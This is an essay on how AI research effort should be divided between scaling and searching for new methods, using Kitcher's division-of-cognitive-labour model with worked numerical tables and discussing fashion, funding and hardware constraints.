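LeCun's and Silver's companies each raised about a billion dollars in the first half of 2026, before either had a product. The best-known evidence for their methods is older than the companies. In June 2025, LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from video by predicting a summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. After training on more than a million hours of video and only 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. It succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects, which is useful but far from general intelligence.

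Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. In 2025 he and others at DeepMind let a program discover its own rule for reinforcement learning, and that rule beat the ones people had designed on a standard set of Atari games. Few real jobs offer the clear scores and endless practice that Go and Atari games do.

Chollet's case has become harder to make. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test whether a machine can learn a new rule from a few examples, and language models did very badly on it for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the first version. Chollet and his colleagues have since made harder versions.

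### The division of scientific labour

An investor in one of these companies need not expect it to succeed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why in his 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. Suppose a fixed number of scientists can choose between two methods. Each extra person raises a method's chance of success, but usually by less than the person before. If every scientist picks the method most likely to work, nobody tries the other, even though the hundredth person adds almost nothing and might add a lot by being the first to try the other method. The field does best when moving one more scientist from either method to the other would no longer help.

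For a simple case, take 100 researchers and a breakthrough that has a 10% chance of existing. It is worth 1,000 units however many people find it. If it exists, each person who searches has an independent 5% chance of finding it. Everyone else does ordinary work worth one unit. If n people search, the expected total is:

$$0.1 \times 1000 \times (1 - 0.95^n) + (100 - n)$$

Here 0.95ⁿ is the chance that all n searchers miss a breakthrough that exists.

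| Searchers | Chance of a breakthrough | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 10 | 4.0% | 130 |
| 32 | 8.1% | 149 |
| 60 | 9.5% | 135 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 99 |

The first searcher adds 5 expected units and gives up one unit of ordinary work. Each later searcher adds 5% less than the one before, because someone else is more likely to have found the breakthrough already. The 32nd adds 1.02 units and the 33rd only 0.97, which is less than the unit given up, so the best number is 32. In about 92% of cases the search fails and the field ends up with 68 units of ordinary work instead of 100, but on average the gains in the other 8% outweigh that loss.

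So a person can agree with Hanson that a breakthrough probably doesn't exist and still want a third of the field to look for one. The answer depends on the inputs, though. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Searchers | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it exists | 18 | 3.0% |
| 20% chance that it exists | 45 | 18% |
| Worth 500 units | 18 | 6.0% |
| Worth 10,000 units | 77 | 9.8% |
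| Each searcher has a 2% chance | 35 | 5.1% |
| Each searcher has a 10% chance | 22 | 9.0% |

If each searcher is more likely to succeed, fewer may be worth adding, because a small team will probably find the breakthrough if it exists. If the chance that it exists falls to 2%, or its value to 200 units, or each searcher's chance of finding it to 1%, even the first searcher only breaks even.

The best number doesn't depend on the size of the field, as long as the field has enough people. With 1,000 researchers and the original figures, it is still 32, or 3% of them. A larger field might gain more from a breakthrough, but even if the breakthrough's value also rose tenfold, the best number would be only 77.

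Fewer people should also search after a search fails. If 32 people search and find nothing, the chance that the breakthrough exists falls from 10% to 2.1%, and only two people should keep looking. AI researchers have been searching for general principles for 70 years, which is a good reason for pessimism. But earlier researchers had far less computing power, so they could have tried the right idea and seen it fail.

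The case also leaves out the harm a breakthrough could do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If a sudden advance could do great harm, its expected value is lower and might be negative, in which case nobody should search for it.

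### Fashion, funding and the hardware lottery

No one assigns researchers this way, so the number of searchers could be much too low or too high. Each searcher has only a 0.5% chance of success (10% × 5%), so people who mainly want to be right, or to keep their jobs, will choose ordinary work. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can draw people to a neglected method, since it offers a better chance of being first. But ambition can also draw too many. If the finder received credit worth the full 1,000 units, 99 people would find it worthwhile to search, because each would count the chance of beating the others as a gain. Credit worth about 400 units would attract the right number.

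The calculation assumes that searchers fail independently, but fashion reduces the variety of ideas as well as the number of people searching. If 32 people follow only four ideas, and each idea has a 5% chance, the chance of a breakthrough falls from 8.1% to 1.9% and the expected total falls to 87 units, less than if nobody had searched. Chollet thinks that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry so heavily into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can test that figure, but most of the field had neglected neural networks in favor of hand-written rules by the early 1970s, and today's AI descends from the work of the minority who continued to study them.

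Funding has a similar effect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the vast investment in scaling "misplaced" in TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. In the worked case, if ordinary work became five times as valuable, even the first searcher would only break even. So while scaling pays this well, a company may be sensible to keep nearly everyone on it. That leaves too few people searching for a breakthrough only if part of the breakthrough's value goes to people outside the company, as it did when Google published the transformer and its rivals built on it.

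Hooker described another obstacle in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea can win out over a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Researchers had worked out the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only after people began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team managed a similar task with a handful of graphics chips. Transformers suit such chips well because much of their training can run in parallel. A method that has to work step by step, or that uses many small irregular calculations, starts at a disadvantage.

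In Kitcher's terms, unsuitable hardware lowers each searcher's chance of success, because even someone with the right idea may get a poor result and give up. If that chance falls from 5% to 1%, searching is no longer worthwhile, although the breakthrough is as likely to exist as before. Chips and software that restored the 5% chance would raise the best expected total from 100 units to 149, so in this example it would be worth spending up to 49 units on them before anyone knew which idea they would help. Unconventional AI, a company founded in 2025, is attempting something like this by designing computers that use the physical behaviour of their circuits to do a neural network's calculations.
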